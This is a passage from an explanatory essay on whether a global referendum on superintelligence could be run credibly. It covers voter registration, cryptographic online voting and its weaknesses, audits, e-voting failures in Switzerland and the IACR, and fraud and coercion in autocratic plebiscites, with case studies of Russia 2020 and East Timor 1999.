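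The company told Fortune (2025) that it stores no biometric data and that verification information stays on the user's phone. However, any system that detects second enrolments has to keep something to compare new irises with. World splits the iris codes into encrypted pieces held by separate organisations, so that none of them can read the codes alone. This does protect the data, but most voters would have to take it on trust.

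### Personhood credentials

*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes a more general system. A personhood credential is a digital certificate showing that its holder is a real person, and the issuer must not give anyone more than one. The issuer could be a government, a company or a charity, and it need not use biometrics. The holder proves to a website that they have a valid credential without revealing which one it is. The website sees only a pseudonym, which is the same each time the holder returns but different on every other site. In a referendum, a second ballot from the same credential would come with the same pseudonym, so the organisers could reject it without learning the voter's name.

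The limit of one credential per person applies to each issuer separately, and Adler and colleagues want several issuers to compete because a single one would have too much power over users. A person could therefore hold a handful of credentials. That is no problem for a website trying to keep out a million bots, but in a referendum it would mean a handful of votes. To prevent this, the organisers would have to either accept credentials from only one issuer, which would create the concentration of power the proposal is meant to avoid, or link each person's credentials together, which would weaken the privacy it is meant to protect.

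The proposal also acknowledges that people might sell or lend their credentials, that refugees might struggle to get one, and that a hostile government could keep the necessary hardware out of the country. An Orb is a physical device that officials can seize, so a register meant to bypass governments would still depend on their permission in the countries where independence from them mattered most.

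The issuer could cheat by creating credentials for people who don't exist. With an ordinary roll, neighbours can check whether the people listed at an address really live there. An anonymous register doesn't allow this check, so the public would have to rely on auditors.

### Voting without a roll

Officials can stop most double voting without a list of voters. South Africa had no voter roll for its first democratic election, in April 1994. Voters showed an identity document or a temporary voter card, and officials marked their hands with ink that showed up under ultraviolet light. Nearly 20 million people voted. The same method could include many people whom governments have never registered, if everyone voted in person within the few days before the ink wore off.

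But ink that stops people from voting twice doesn't stop officials from adding ballots to the box, and without a voter roll nobody can show that a district recorded more votes than it has voters. South Africa had serious allegations of fraud in the province of KwaZulu-Natal, and the main parties accepted the result there anyway.

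## Could billions of ballots be cast and counted, online or on paper?

Voting in person would require a polling station within reach of almost every adult on Earth. India's 2024 general election is the best guide to what that would take. The German broadcaster DW cites an Indian rule that every settlement must have a polling station within two kilometres. Officials opened more than 1.05 million stations, according to the Election Commission of India. They spread voting over seven phases and 44 days, largely so that the same security forces could guard one region after another.

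### India's election, six times over

The table scales India's figures up to the world's 5.9 billion adults. The staff and vehicle figures below come from the chief election commissioner's briefing, as reported in BTA's *India Sets World Record with 642 Mln Voters*.

| | India, 2024 | World referendum at the same rates |
|---|---|---|
| Registered voters | 980 million | 5.9 billion |
| Votes | 646 million | 3.9 billion |
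| Polling stations | 1.05 million | 6.3 million |
| Staff | 15 million | 90 million |
| Vehicles | 400,000 | 2.4 million |

A world vote might need fewer staff than this. The Election Commission of India's *India set to celebrate world’s biggest festival of democracy* (2024) lists 1.8 million staff for the 166 million voters in the first phase. At that ratio, a world vote would need about 64 million. Either way, 1% to 1.5% of the electorate would have to work for a few days. Most countries already recruit such people for their own elections, often teachers and civil servants.

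India also used 5.5 million electronic voting machines, according to France 24's *India's mammoth elections* (2024). The machines have no internet connection. The voter presses a button, and a printer shows a paper slip behind a window for seven seconds before it drops into a sealed box. Machines save a lot of time when dozens of candidates are standing, but a yes-or-no vote could be held without them. Paper for 5.9 billion postcard-sized ballots would weigh about 7,300 tonnes and fit on one small cargo ship.

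Billions of ballots could be counted by hand in one evening, because every polling station can count at the same time. At India's turnout, each station would have about 620 ballots. At five seconds per ballot, a team would finish in under an hour and have time for a second count. If each station then posted its result on the door, both campaigns could photograph the results and use them to check the official total.

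Indonesia already holds elections that are harder to count than a single-question referendum. In February 2024 it held a one-day election for more than 200 million registered voters at some 820,000 polling stations, where staff counted up to five different paper ballots per voter by hand. After a similar election in 2019, nearly 900 poll workers died, many of whom had existing illnesses and had worked long shifts. Counting only one question would shorten the shifts considerably.

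The cost is harder to estimate. India's government put the cost of running the 2014 election at about 38.7 billion rupees, or roughly 75 US cents per registered voter. Canada's 2021 election cost more than 600 million Canadian dollars, or about US$17 per voter. At these rates, a world referendum would cost between $4.5 billion and $100 billion. Most adults live in countries where wages are closer to India's, so the cost would probably be in the lower half of that range. Campaign spending would be extra. Before India's 2024 election, the Centre for Media Studies in Delhi expected total spending of about $16 billion, most of it by parties and candidates.

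War is a more serious obstacle than cost. In Afghanistan's 2019 presidential election, about a third of the planned polling centres stayed closed because of fighting, and only about one in five registered voters cast a valid vote. Organisers of a world referendum would have to leave some districts out, wait for a ceasefire or find another way for people there to vote.

### How a verifiable online vote works

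Online voting would save most of the travel, but it couldn't replace polling stations. In November 2025 the International Telecommunication Union, the UN's telecoms agency, estimated that 2.2 billion people were offline. Well over a billion of them must be adults. In the poorest countries only about a quarter of people use the internet, so a purely online vote would favour rich countries. Organisers would have to decide whether to offer online voting alongside paper.

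The most promising designs use end-to-end verifiable voting. Voters can check that the system recorded their ballot, and anyone can check the count, without learning how any individual voted. A typical system has five steps.

The voter first needs a credential, a digital key that the organisers issue to each person on the electoral roll. The voter's device signs the ballot with this key. If the roll is accurate, the server can then reject ballots from ineligible people and count only one ballot per person.

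The device then encrypts the vote. Treat a yes as 1 and a no as 0. The organisers choose a number g, keep a private key x, and publish h = gˣ, using a kind of arithmetic in which nobody can feasibly work back from h to x. To encrypt a vote v, the device picks a random number r and sends a pair of numbers:

encrypted vote = (gʳ, gᵛ × hʳ)

Because r is different each time, two encrypted yes votes look nothing alike, and someone who intercepts a ballot learns nothing about the vote. The device adds a proof that the hidden number is either 0 or 1, without revealing which. Without this proof, a voter could encrypt 1,000 and add a thousand yes votes to the total.

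In the third step, the server posts every encrypted ballot on a public list. Each voter gets a short tracking code and can look it up on the list. If a dishonest official deletes or alters the ballot, the code no longer matches.

Fourth, the organisers combine the ballots by multiplying all the pairs together. This adds the exponents and produces an encryption of the total number of yes votes. Anyone can repeat the multiplication, so an official can't substitute a false total. Cryptographers call this homomorphic tallying, and it suits a yes-or-no question well because nobody has to decrypt any individual ballot. For ballots with many options, organisers often use mixing instead. Several servers take turns to shuffle and re-encrypt the ballots, with a proof that none has gone missing. This breaks the link between voters and votes before anyone decrypts the ballots.

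The last step is decryption. A single official who held the key x could read every ballot, so the organisers split it among several trustees. Enough of them must cooperate to decrypt the total, and each publishes a proof that they did their part correctly.

### An infected phone and a watching relative

All five steps can work correctly and still produce the wrong result. If malware on a phone encrypts a no when the voter taps yes, the server will post, combine and decrypt the no. The tracking code will match, because it refers to the altered ballot.

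One defence is to let voters challenge the phone. After the phone encrypts a vote, the voter can refuse to cast the ballot and ask the phone for the random number r. A second device then uses r to check whether the pair contains a yes. The voter must discard that ballot and start again, because anyone who knows r can prove what was in it. Voters' challenges are unpredictable, so the malware risks exposure each time it alters a vote.

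Few voters would bother to check their votes on a second device, according to *Internet voting is insecure and should not be used in public elections* (2026), a statement by 21 computer scientists published by Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy. Voters find it strange that they can check a vote only if they throw it away instead of casting it. The second device may also carry malware.

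In Estonia, where checking is simpler, a record of nearly 10% of online voters checked their vote in the 2024 European election, according to the Estonian Information System Authority's *I-voting* (2025). That rate is enough to expose a large attack. If malware changed a million votes and 10% of the victims checked on a clean device, 100,000 people would notice.

But a voter who meant to vote yes and sees a no cannot prove to officials that the phone was at fault. Princeton CITP argues that officials cannot cancel an election because some voters make unproven claims. They might well take 100,000 complaints seriously, but then the losing side would only need to organise 100,000 false ones.

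When people vote online at home, a relative can coerce them without malware, just by watching. A husband can look over his wife's shoulder, and an employer can collect the staff's phones. In a polling booth, a voter can promise to vote one way and then vote the other. Coercion resistance means that voters cannot prove to a buyer or a bully how they voted, and no encryption can provide it while the bully is in the room. Postal voting has the same weakness, and even in polling booths people can photograph their ballots.

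To protect voters from coercion, Estonia lets people vote again. Only the last online vote counts, and a paper vote replaces it. Someone pressured by a relative can therefore change their vote once the relative leaves the room, unless the relative keeps the voter's identity card until the polls close.

Vote buying could also spread much further online. If a voter can extract r from the software, a buyer can recompute the encrypted pair, find it on the public list and pay automatically. A buyer at a polling station must deal with voters one at a time, but an app run from another country could handle millions.

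### Estonia and Russia

Estonia has offered online voting since 2005. In its local elections of October 2025, 270,818 of 594,117 voters (46%) voted online, according to the official results page, Valimised.ee's *Local elections 2025* (2025). The share was similar in 2021. In the Council of Europe's *Local Elections in Estonia* (2025), the organisation's observers called the 2025 elections, including the online voting, well organised and transparent. This is good evidence about how the elections were run, but observers cannot check voters' computers for malware.

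A world referendum would lack most of what makes the Estonian system work. Estonia has about a million eligible voters, and nearly all of them hold a state identity card with a cryptographic chip. A signatory of the 2026 statement, replying to a reader's comment, pointed out that voters must also trust the card's makers not to have built in a backdoor. Honest makers can also make mistakes, and in 2017 Estonia had to suspend the digital certificates of some 760,000 cards after researchers found a flaw in the chips.

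Estonians also vote on a computer and can check their vote on a second device, a phone, but many of the world's internet users have only a phone. Estonia planned to allow phone voting in 2025, but its electoral committee narrowly voted to delay it because of doubts about how to audit it (Baltic News' *Estonia’s mobile voting delayed by auditing concerns* (2025)).

In Russia, the main concern about online voting is that the government runs the server. Nearly two million people in Moscow voted online in the September 2021 parliamentary election. Officials published the online results many hours after most of the paper count. In several districts, opposition candidates led in the paper count but lost once officials added the online votes. The authorities blamed the delay on the option to change an online vote, which they had introduced to protect voters from pressure. Nobody outside the government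 could check that explanation properly, and the losing candidates called the result fraudulent. By the 2024 presidential election, online voting was available in 29 regions.

Repeat voting therefore helped voters in Estonia but gave officials in Russia an excuse. The difference depended largely on whether outsiders could check what the officials did.

### Two ballot boxes that nobody could open

The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), the professional body of the people who invent these systems, held its 2025 annual election with Helios, an open-source verifiable voting system. It split the key among three trustees, all of whom had to take part in decrypting the result. One trustee, Moti Yung, lost his share. The IACR called this "an honest but unfortunate human mistake" and said that nobody could now recover the result, in an announcement that Gutmann (2025) reproduced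 in a mailing-list post, *When your security is too secure*.

The association reran the election from 21 November to 20 December, according to the technology news site DIGIT. This time any two of the three trustees could decrypt the result (Schneier, 2026, *Entries Tagged "voting"*). A rerun was fairly easy because the electorate is tiny. The IACR (2022) reported only 645 votes in its election that year.

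Requiring only two of the three keys greatly reduces the risk of losing the whole election. If each trustee has a 5% chance of losing a key, that risk falls from about 14% to 0.7%. The change also weakens secrecy, because two dishonest trustees can now read everyone's ballot, where it previously took three.

Trustees might also deliberately withhold their keys. If China, the United States and seven other countries each appointed a trustee, and decryption required all nine keys, any government that expected to lose could void the vote by withholding its key. If any five keys were enough, it would take five governments to void the vote or to break the secrecy of the ballot. That is probably the best available balance, but only if no bloc can control five of the trustees.

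A similar failure occurred in the Swiss canton of Basel-Stadt in a national vote on 8 March 2026. Officials couldn't open the electronic ballot box, so 2,048 votes went uncounted. They tried three USB sticks with the correct code, but none worked, according to Swissinfo's *E-voting debacle in Basel* (2026). Nearly all the affected voters were Swiss citizens abroad, for whom online voting was supposed to solve the problem of late postal ballots. After hearing of the failure, one of them asked for another way to vote, but the canton said it was too late.

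Too few votes were lost for the authorities to worry about the outcome, but Balthasar Glättli, a Green member of parliament, said a very close vote would have had to be repeated. Prosecutors later found signs that raised an initial suspicion of electoral fraud, and Basel suspended its online voting trial until the end of the year, Swissinfo reported. Swissinfo also reported that, according to the authorities, Swiss Post, which supplies the voting system, was not at fault, and that three other cantons received permission to continue in June.

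Switzerland has been unusually cautious with online voting, which limited the damage. Federal rules let each canton offer it to at most 30% of its voters, with a national limit of 10%, but no more than about 1% of voters nationwide have had access at any vote since trials restarted in 2023. Switzerland had to stop using an earlier system in 2019, after outside experts examined the published code of its successor and found a serious flaw that affected both.

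Swiss Post now pays people who find flaws in its e-voting system. By the end of March 2026, it had received 1,108 reports, six of them of high severity, and paid €244,900 in rewards, according to the Swiss Federal Chancellery's risk assessment, *Risikobeurteilung Vote électronique der Bundeskanzlei 2026-2* (2026). Nobody has broken into the system in its annual public tests. The Chancellery considers it unlikely that even a well-funded political attacker could change votes unnoticed, but it sees a high likelihood that such an attacker could keep people from voting by bringing the system down.

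The assessment came out after the Basel failure, yet the Chancellery concluded that the situation had not changed substantially since January. It also rated the loss of votes already cast as unlikely, even though 2,048 people in Basel had lost theirs. That rating is defensible, since nine earlier rounds of voting had passed without such a loss.

### The security debate

Most independent experts on election security oppose online voting in public elections. In 2018 the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine concluded that the internet "should not be used" at that time to return marked ballots, as quoted in Verified Voting's *Casting Votes Safely* (2024). In *Going from Bad to Worse* (2021), Sunoo Park, Michael Specter, Neha Narula and Ronald Rivest applied the argument to blockchains, which are shared databases that are very hard to alter. A blockchain can preserve a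 ballot once it arrives, but it can't stop malware from changing the ballot before then.

Park and her co-authors argue that online banking is a poor model for online voting because banks can detect fraud and refund the customer. Customers can check every payment on their bank statement and dispute any of them. A secret ballot rules out a similar record of how each person voted, and a refund can't reverse a stolen election.

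In the 2026 statement, 21 scientists go further than the National Academies did, arguing that no known or foreseeable technology can make internet voting secure. Their strongest point is that an attacker on another continent who finds one flaw in a voting app may be able to change a million votes, while stealing a million paper votes takes many helpers in many places, some of whom will probably get caught or talk.

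Much of the recent argument concerns VoteSecure, open-source software that the company Free and Fair developed for the Mobile Voting Foundation of Bradley Tusk, an American investor. The foundation announced in November 2025 that secure mobile voting was "within reach". Computer scientists soon described serious flaws. In January 2026 Vanessa Teague and Olivier Pereira published another, which allows a clash attack. In such an attack, the system gives the same tracking code to two people who voted the same way. Both find the code on the public list and feel reassured, but only one of their ballots is there, so the attacker can put a false vote in place of the other.

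Joe Kiniry and Daniel Zimmerman of Free and Fair replied that they shared many of the critics' goals but differed on "what is achievable—and meaningful—in unsupervised voting environments". This amounts to arguing that voting outside a polling station will always carry some risk, and that software should reduce it as far as possible. Princeton CITP reads the reply as an admission that the critics are right, which goes further than the quoted words.

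Advocates of mobile voting have a better case when they compare it with how some people vote now. Many American states already let soldiers and citizens abroad return ballots by email or fax, which are much easier to tamper with than a well-designed app. Tusk also argues that phone voting would raise turnout in elections that a small and unrepresentative minority now decides. A soldier abroad may reasonably accept a small risk of losing a vote in order to cast one. But a successful attack on a world referendum on superintelligence would harm everyone, and governments and companies would have far more reason to attempt it than to attack a city election.

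Attacks are also getting easier to carry out. AI agents carried out many more cyberattacks in 2026 than before, mostly with familiar methods but faster and more persistently. The Swiss Federal Chancellery says that AI has not yet had a disruptive effect on cyber threats, but it bases this on a badly outdated government report about the second half of 2024.

Voting on paper can also compromise ballot secrecy. In September 2026 Schneier quoted a researcher who had given an AI coding agent a four-year-old paper about a flaw in ballot scanners. Using the agent and publicly available records, the researcher recovered the order in which people had cast their ballots in Georgia's primary that May. Matching that order with the list of early voters can reveal how individuals voted. Officials release these ballot records so that the public can check the count, so the organizers of a world referendum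 would have to decide carefully how much detail to publish. The attack did not change any votes, however, and officials still had the original paper ballots.

### Checking the count with a sample

Paper ballots let officials check a computer's count, or a dishonest clerk's addition, without recounting everything. In a risk-limiting audit, they draw ballots at random and examine them by hand until they have strong evidence that the announced winner really won. If the evidence never becomes strong enough, they count every ballot. The risk limit, α, is the largest chance that the audit will confirm a wrong result.

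Mark Lindeman, Philip Stark and Vincent Yates published a simple auditing method, BRAVO, in 2012. (Philip Stark, a Berkeley statistician and one of the 21 signatories, is not the campaigner Jim Stark.) Suppose officials announce that yes has won by 55% to 45%. The auditors start with the number 1. They multiply it by 1.1, which is 55% divided by 50%, each time they draw a yes ballot, and by 0.9 each time they draw a no. They stop when the number reaches 1/α, which is 20 for a risk limit of 5%.

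If the announced result is right, yes ballots come up often enough to push the number upwards. If the vote was really a tie or a win for no, the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The average number of ballots they need is about

sample ≈ 2 ln(1/α) / m²

where m is the margin, the winner's lead as a share of the votes. The size of the electorate doesn't appear in the formula, for the same reason that a survey of the world needs no more people than a survey of France.

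| Result | Margin | Ballots to examine, at α = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 55% to 45% | 10% | 600 |
| 50.5% to 49.5% | 1% | 60,000 |
| 50.4% to 49.6% | 0.8% | 94,000 |
| 50.05% to 49.95% | 0.1% | 6 million |

Even the 6 million ballots in the last row are only about one in 650 of those cast. Drawing them would be the hard part, because auditors would need a list showing how many ballots each box contains, a random draw that both sides trust (officials in Colorado roll dice in public) and access to boxes in every country. India already compares paper slips with the machine totals at about 20,000 polling stations, but it always checks five stations per local area, however close the result.

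Some governments might refuse to let the auditors in. The cautious solution is to treat every ballot the auditors cannot inspect as a vote for the losing side. If countries with 5% of the ballots refused, the audit could confirm a yes only if yes led by more than about five percentage points.

An audit also works only if the paper ballots are genuine. If officials stuff a box or swap its contents overnight, even an accurate audit will count false ballots. Sealed boxes, observers from both sides and a written record of everyone who handled the ballots reduce this risk, where governments allow them.

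Online votes leave no paper that the voter has checked, so this kind of audit cannot cover them. Suppose 3.3 billion people vote, a billion of them online, and yes leads by 26.4 million. An attacker could reverse the result by switching just over 13.2 million votes, or 1.3% of those cast online. If the organisers adopted Switzerland's 10% cap and about 330 million people voted online, the attacker would have to switch about 4% of the online votes. The result would be safe from any online attack only if one side's lead on paper was larger than the total number of online votes. With the 10% cap, that would require a lead of about 11 percentage points among paper votes.

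## What would the result mean where people cannot vote freely?

If a government can jail the people who campaign against it, or fill in the ballots itself, even an accurate count of the ballots may show little except what that government wanted.

### How many people live in autocracies?

The usual source for such figures is Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a research project at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden. It combines ratings by thousands of scholars and sorts countries into four types. A closed autocracy has no multiparty election for the executive. An electoral autocracy holds such elections, but they are not fair enough, or speech is not free enough, for voters to have a real choice. An electoral democracy meets those standards. A liberal democracy also has courts and a parliament that restrain the government.

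*Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 74% of the world's people, or about 6 billion, lived in autocracies at the end of 2025. Of the world's people, 28% lived in closed autocracies and 46% in electoral autocracies.

These figures depend heavily on India, which V-Dem counts as an electoral autocracy. India has about 1.46 billion people, or 18% of humanity, so counting it as a democracy would cut the share of people living in autocracies to roughly 56%. Our World in Data uses the same classification and reports that the number of people with democratic rights fell from 3.9 billion in 2016 to 2.2 billion in 2025. India accounts for most of that fall.

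V-Dem does not include India among the borderline countries in its "grey zone", such as Indonesia and Mexico. Freedom House, an American monitoring group, rates India more favourably, calling it "partly free". In 2024 Indian voters took away the ruling party's majority in parliament, which seldom happens where officials invent the results. For a referendum, the narrower question is whether people can hear both sides, vote in secret and get an honest count. China would fail that test. India would probably still pass, though the recent mass omissions from its electoral rolls make this less certain.

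### Votes that rulers rarely lose

Autocrats have held referendums since Napoleon asked the French to approve a new constitution in 1800. *Explaining the Paradox of Plebiscites* (Qvortrup, O'Leary and Wintrobe, 2018) analysed 162 of them, held between 1800 and 2012. Yes votes of 99% tended to occur in autocracies with many ethnic groups and, to some extent, under personal dictators, but generally not in communist states. A near-unanimous result therefore depends partly on what kind of ruler holds the vote. According to *The Rise of Referendums* (Qvortrup, 2017), autocracies have held fewer referendums in recent decades, while democracies have held more.

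A dictator may benefit from holding a vote even when everyone knows the result in advance. Penadés and Velasco (2024) found in *The Effect of Referendums on Autocratic Survival* that dictatorships that hold plebiscites, meaning referendums called by the executive, last longer than those that don't. A secret opponent who sees a huge yes vote cannot tell how many others are also pretending to support the ruler, and so stays home instead of joining a protest. The vote also deters rivals inside the regime, which makes palace coups less likely.

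Penadés and Velasco also found plebiscites more likely where a dictator's position might be less stable, for instance under military rule or early in a regime's life. This makes it less convincing to explain the pattern by saying that secure dictators are more willing to hold votes. If Penadés and Velasco are right, a world referendum would give every autocrat a chance to stage a show of support, whatever the question.

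Referendums under authoritarian rule typically have high turnout and a yes share approaching 100%, according to *Populist and authoritarian referendums* (Collin, 2019), which draws on David Altman's book *Direct Democracy Worldwide* (2011). Seven sub-Saharan African countries held referendums between 2000 and 2018 on letting presidents stay in office longer. All seven passed, with an average turnout of 75% and an average yes share of 88%. In Latin America, which has had both dictatorships and democracies, voters approved only 64 of the 109 referendums that authorities launched over 40 years, Swissinfo reported.

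| Vote | Political system | Turnout | Yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rwanda 2015, longer presidency | Autocracy | 98% | 98% |
| Guinea 2001, longer presidency | Autocracy | 87% | 98% |
| Uganda 2005, end of term limits | Autocracy | 47% | 92% |
| Cuba 2022, same-sex marriage and family law | Autocracy | 74% | 67% |
| Turkey 2017, stronger presidency | Autocracy | 85% | 51% |
| Chile 2022, new constitution | Democracy, compulsory voting | 86% | 38% |
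| Uruguay 2022, repeal of parts of a law | Democracy, compulsory voting | 86% | 49% |
| Netherlands 2016, EU treaty with Ukraine | Democracy | 32% | 38% |

The yes share separates the two groups better than turnout does, but Cuba and Turkey show that it isn't reliable either. In *Citizens at the Polls*, Altman and Altman call the Cuban vote far more competitive than earlier ones there. Turkey held three constitutional referendums between 2007 and 2017. Turnout rose each time while the yes share fell from 69% to 51%, which Collin reads as a sign of growing opposition to the president's accumulation of power. So a vote in an unfree country can still reveal something about public opinion, although observers had serious complaints about the Turkish campaign and count in 2017.

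### How a government gets 98%

The easiest way for a government to get the result it wants is to stop the other side from campaigning. Before Egypt's constitutional referendum in January 2014, police arrested activists for putting up posters that called for a no vote. The official result was 98% yes, but turnout was only 39% because many opponents boycotted the vote. Where campaigning for a no vote is dangerous, staying at home may be the safest way to oppose the proposal.

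Governments therefore work hard to raise turnout, often through employers. A manager can order staff to vote and demand proof that they did. Many Russian employees said their managers did this in 2020. Such pressure raises turnout even if every ballot stays secret, mainly among teachers, hospital workers and others who depend on the state for their wages. These workers may assume that someone will find out how they voted.

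A government may also watch people as they mark their ballots. When Nazi Germany asked Austrians to approve its annexation of their country in 1938, the ballot had a large circle for yes and a small one for no. Many people marked it openly because using a voting booth looked suspicious, and officials announced that 99.7% had voted yes. A voting booth or coercion-resistant voting software protects only voters who believe that it works.

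Finally, officials can invent votes. Napoleon's government announced about 3 million yes votes in 1800, but the historian Claude Langlois later found that the interior ministry, run by Napoleon's brother Lucien, had invented roughly half of them. In South Vietnam's 1955 referendum, officials credited the winner, Ngo Dinh Diem, with about 605,000 votes in Saigon, which had 450,000 registered voters. Officials who keep the total below the number of registered voters may still leave signs of fraud in the figures.

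### What Russia's numbers gave away

In the summer of 2020, Russians voted on 206 constitutional amendments with a single yes or no for the whole package. One amendment allowed Vladimir Putin to run for president twice more and possibly stay in office until 2036. Others promised popular measures, such as regular pension increases, and probably won over some people who were not firm supporters of Putin.

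Russia's vote did not legally count as a referendum, so the usual rules did not apply. Because of Covid-19 it lasted a week, and officials set up makeshift polling stations in streets and workplaces, where observers could do little. According to official figures cited in Riddle's *Where was the people's will in Russia's referendum*, almost 60 million people, four fifths of all who voted, did so before the main day. The official result was 78% yes on a turnout of 68%.

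Every polling station reports a turnout and a yes share, so a statistician can plot each station as a dot. In an honest vote, the dots usually form a single cloud. Turnout varies, but the yes share is about the same at high-turnout stations as at low-turnout ones, and a bar chart of turnout has one smooth peak.

Stuffing ballot boxes moves a station's dot up and to the right. Suppose a station has 1,000 registered voters and 450 of them vote, 293 of them yes, so turnout is 45% and the yes share is 65%. If an official adds 350 false yes ballots, both figures rise to 80%. If this happens at thousands of stations, their dots form a second cloud.

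Kobak, Shpilkin and Pshenitchnikov (2020), in *Suspect peaks in Russia's “referendum” results*, plotted all 96,765 Russian polling stations by turnout and yes vote and found two clusters. The first centred on about 43% turnout and 65% yes, while the second began at about 70% turnout and 75% yes. The official national result fell between them, so few polling stations had results close to it.

Two clouds could appear without fraud. Villagers may vote at higher rates than city residents and also support the government more, so turnout and yes share would rise together. *Statistical anomalies in 2011-2012 Russian elections revealed by 2D correlation analysis* (2012) states that such links occur in many countries but describes the Russian ones as too strong for this explanation alone.

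Round percentages are much harder to explain without fraud. Russian stations report numbers of ballots, not percentages. A station with 1,020 ballots reaches exactly 85% by reporting 867 yes votes, and an honest official has no reason to favor that number. Honest stations should therefore hit 85.0% about as often as 85.3%. In the Russian data, the number of stations jumped at almost every whole percentage above about 70% turnout and 75% yes, with especially clear peaks at multiples of five. Officials probably chose a target percentage and then calculated the ballot counts to match.

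Officials in some towns were careless. In Klintsy, in western Russia, nearly all the odd-numbered polling stations reported a turnout of 90.0% and the even-numbered ones 91.0%. In Kazan, a city of more than a million people, the stations' results clustered tightly around 65% turnout and 77% yes, which would mean that half of all registered voters voted yes.

Kobak and colleagues also simulated honest votes to estimate how many polling stations would report whole percentages by chance. The real data had 3,670 more of these stations than the simulations, the largest excess in any Russian federal vote since 2000. The excess is only about 4% of all stations, but the test detects falsified results only where officials aimed for a whole number.

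Sergey Shpilkin, one of the three authors, estimated the number of false votes with a different method, which treats the first cloud as honest and the unexplained yes votes at high-turnout stations as suspect. Meduza's *Here's why statisticians are calling Putin's constitutional plebiscite the most fraudulent vote* (2020) reports the result as 65% yes on a turnout of about 45%. That would be some 32 million yes votes, nearly 26 million fewer than the official 57.7 million, although Meduza gives a more cautious figure of over 20 million. The Moscow Times (2020) gave an early estimate of up to 22 million, and *A dual approach to proving electoral fraud using statistics and forensic evidence* (2024) lists an article by Shpilkin titled "Amendments for 27 millions". The estimates range from about a quarter to a third of all the ballots in the official count.

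On these figures, yes would also have won an honest count, so the fraud only enlarged the victory. A larger margin mostly adds prestige in a national vote, but in a world referendum every false vote would go into a common total and could cancel a real vote from another country.

The method can overstate or understate fraud. Honest turnout does not have to follow a smooth curve, so some of the suspect votes may be genuine. But the model classes figures from parts of the Russian Caucasus as realistic because nearly every station there reports almost total turnout and support, which leaves no honest stations for comparison. Election forensics therefore works best where fraud is patchy. A government could defeat it by controlling every station, or by having a computer choose the false numbers, which would avoid the human tendency to pick multiples of five.

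### East Timor, 1999

Voters can sometimes produce a credible result even under severe intimidation. Indonesia invaded East Timor, a former Portuguese colony, in 1975, and at least 100,000 people died from violence, hunger and disease during the occupation. In January 1999 Indonesia's president, B. J. Habibie, unexpectedly offered the territory a choice, and in May Indonesia agreed on the terms with Portugal and the UN. Voters would accept or reject autonomy within Indonesia, and rejection would lead to independence.

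International IDEA's *East Timor* points out that the vote was formally non-binding, since Indonesia's parliament still had to release the territory. The agreement's great weakness was that it left security to Indonesia, whose army supported the militias that were trying to frighten people into accepting autonomy.

The UN mission had less than three months to prepare. Militias attacked supporters of independence and threatened UN staff, and the UN twice postponed the vote. The mission still registered 451,792 people, and an independent electoral commission judged the roll sound, according to notes Scoop published on Secretary-General Kofi Annan's announcement.

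On 30 August, almost 99% of registered voters took part. The Carter Center found peaceful conditions at most polling stations its observers visited. Another observer group, IFET-OP, called the UN's administration of the vote "free and fair" but said the conditions around it were not. The UN brought the ballots to Dili, the capital, and mixed them before counting so that the militias could not find out which districts had voted against them. The result was 344,580 votes against autonomy and 94,388 for it, or 78.5% to 21.5%.

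The intimidation makes this result more convincing, because nearly all of the pressure was for autonomy. If fear changed any votes, real support for independence was probably even higher. A 78.5% vote for autonomy under the same conditions would have been very weak evidence of what voters wanted.

The militias had begun taking revenge before the count was over, and the UN announced the result several days early. Inter Press Service reported that the president of the Security Council called the vote "an accurate reflection of the views of the East Timorese people", but that the Council only asked Indonesia to keep the peace. Militias and Indonesian soldiers then burned much of the territory. International IDEA estimates that the violence killed 1,400 people and displaced 400,000, almost half the population. An Australian-led force landed on 20 September. Indonesia's highest assembly accepted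 the result in October, and East Timor became independent in 2002 after more than two years under UN administration.

Turnout in East Timor was slightly higher than in Rwanda in 2015, so a figure near 99% does not prove fraud. Unlike in Rwanda, outsiders ran the vote in East Timor and could vouch for the number. This took about 1,000 foreign staff for some 450,000 voters. At that ratio, a UN-run vote in China would need 2.4 million foreign staff.

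Mixing the ballots protected the voters, but it also conflicts with the best safeguards against fraud. If officials can't post each station's result on the door, campaigners can't check the total, and statisticians can't look for suspicious patterns in the station figures. Organisers of a world referendum would have to decide, district by district, whether fraud or reprisals posed the greater danger to voters. They would also owe some protection to people who had defied an armed government at their invitation, and the UN had none ready in 1999.

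### One government against every democracy

Suppose a country with 1.1 billion adults, roughly the size of China's electorate, reports 99% turnout and a 99% yes vote on permitting superintelligence. That is 1.08 billion yes votes and 11 million no votes. Now suppose the world's democracies have 1.7 billion eligible voters, a generous estimate because the countries V-Dem classes as democracies have only 2.2 billion people of all ages. If 60% of them vote, and all vote no, they add 1.02 billion no votes, and yes still wins by 47 million.

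Free voters are never unanimous, so the real imbalance would be much worse. What a country contributes to the outcome is its lead, the number of votes by which one side beats the other there:

lead = adults × turnout × (yes share − no share)

The controlled country would produce a lead of 1.07 billion votes. A free country of the same size, with India's 66% turnout and a 55% to 45% split, would produce a lead of about 73 million. The controlled country would therefore have about 15 times as much influence on the result.

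The world has about 4.8 billion other adults. Even if all of them could vote freely, 60% turned out, and those voters split 60% to 40% against, no would lead among them by only 576 million, and yes would still win by about 490 million. A government that wanted superintelligence banned would benefit in the same way, and nobody can be sure which answer Beijing would prefer.

Many democracies would struggle to reach even 60% turnout. Only 32% of Dutch voters took part in the 2016 vote on the EU's treaty with Ukraine, and only 7.5% of Polish voters took part in a 2015 referendum on the electoral system and other matters. In 2022, according to Altman and Altman, five referendums in Italy and three in Slovenia failed because too few people voted. A vote on superintelligence would attract far more interest than most of these did. But even at the 86% turnout that Chile and Uruguay achieved with compulsory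 voting, more than 86% of voters in the democracies would have to vote no to cancel the controlled country's lead.

Low turnout is not necessarily a fault, because some people are content with either answer and others trust their neighbours to decide. A free vote includes the freedom to stay at home, so simply adding up all the ballots rewards governments that force people to vote.

One correction is to give each country a fixed weight equal to its adult population and divide that weight in proportion to its votes. In the first example, "no" would then win by 1.71 billion to 1.09 billion. The fixed weight removes the reward for inflating turnout, but a government could still inflate its "yes" share, and the controlled country would keep about ten times the influence of the free one. The correction would also let the 7.5% of Poles who voted in 2015 decide how their whole country's weight was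 divided.

### What to do with returns that nobody can trust

The most reliable remedy is for outsiders to run the vote, as in East Timor, but they need the government's consent. Indonesia consented under heavy international pressure, and for a small territory. China and Russia are much less likely to let foreigners run a nationwide vote.

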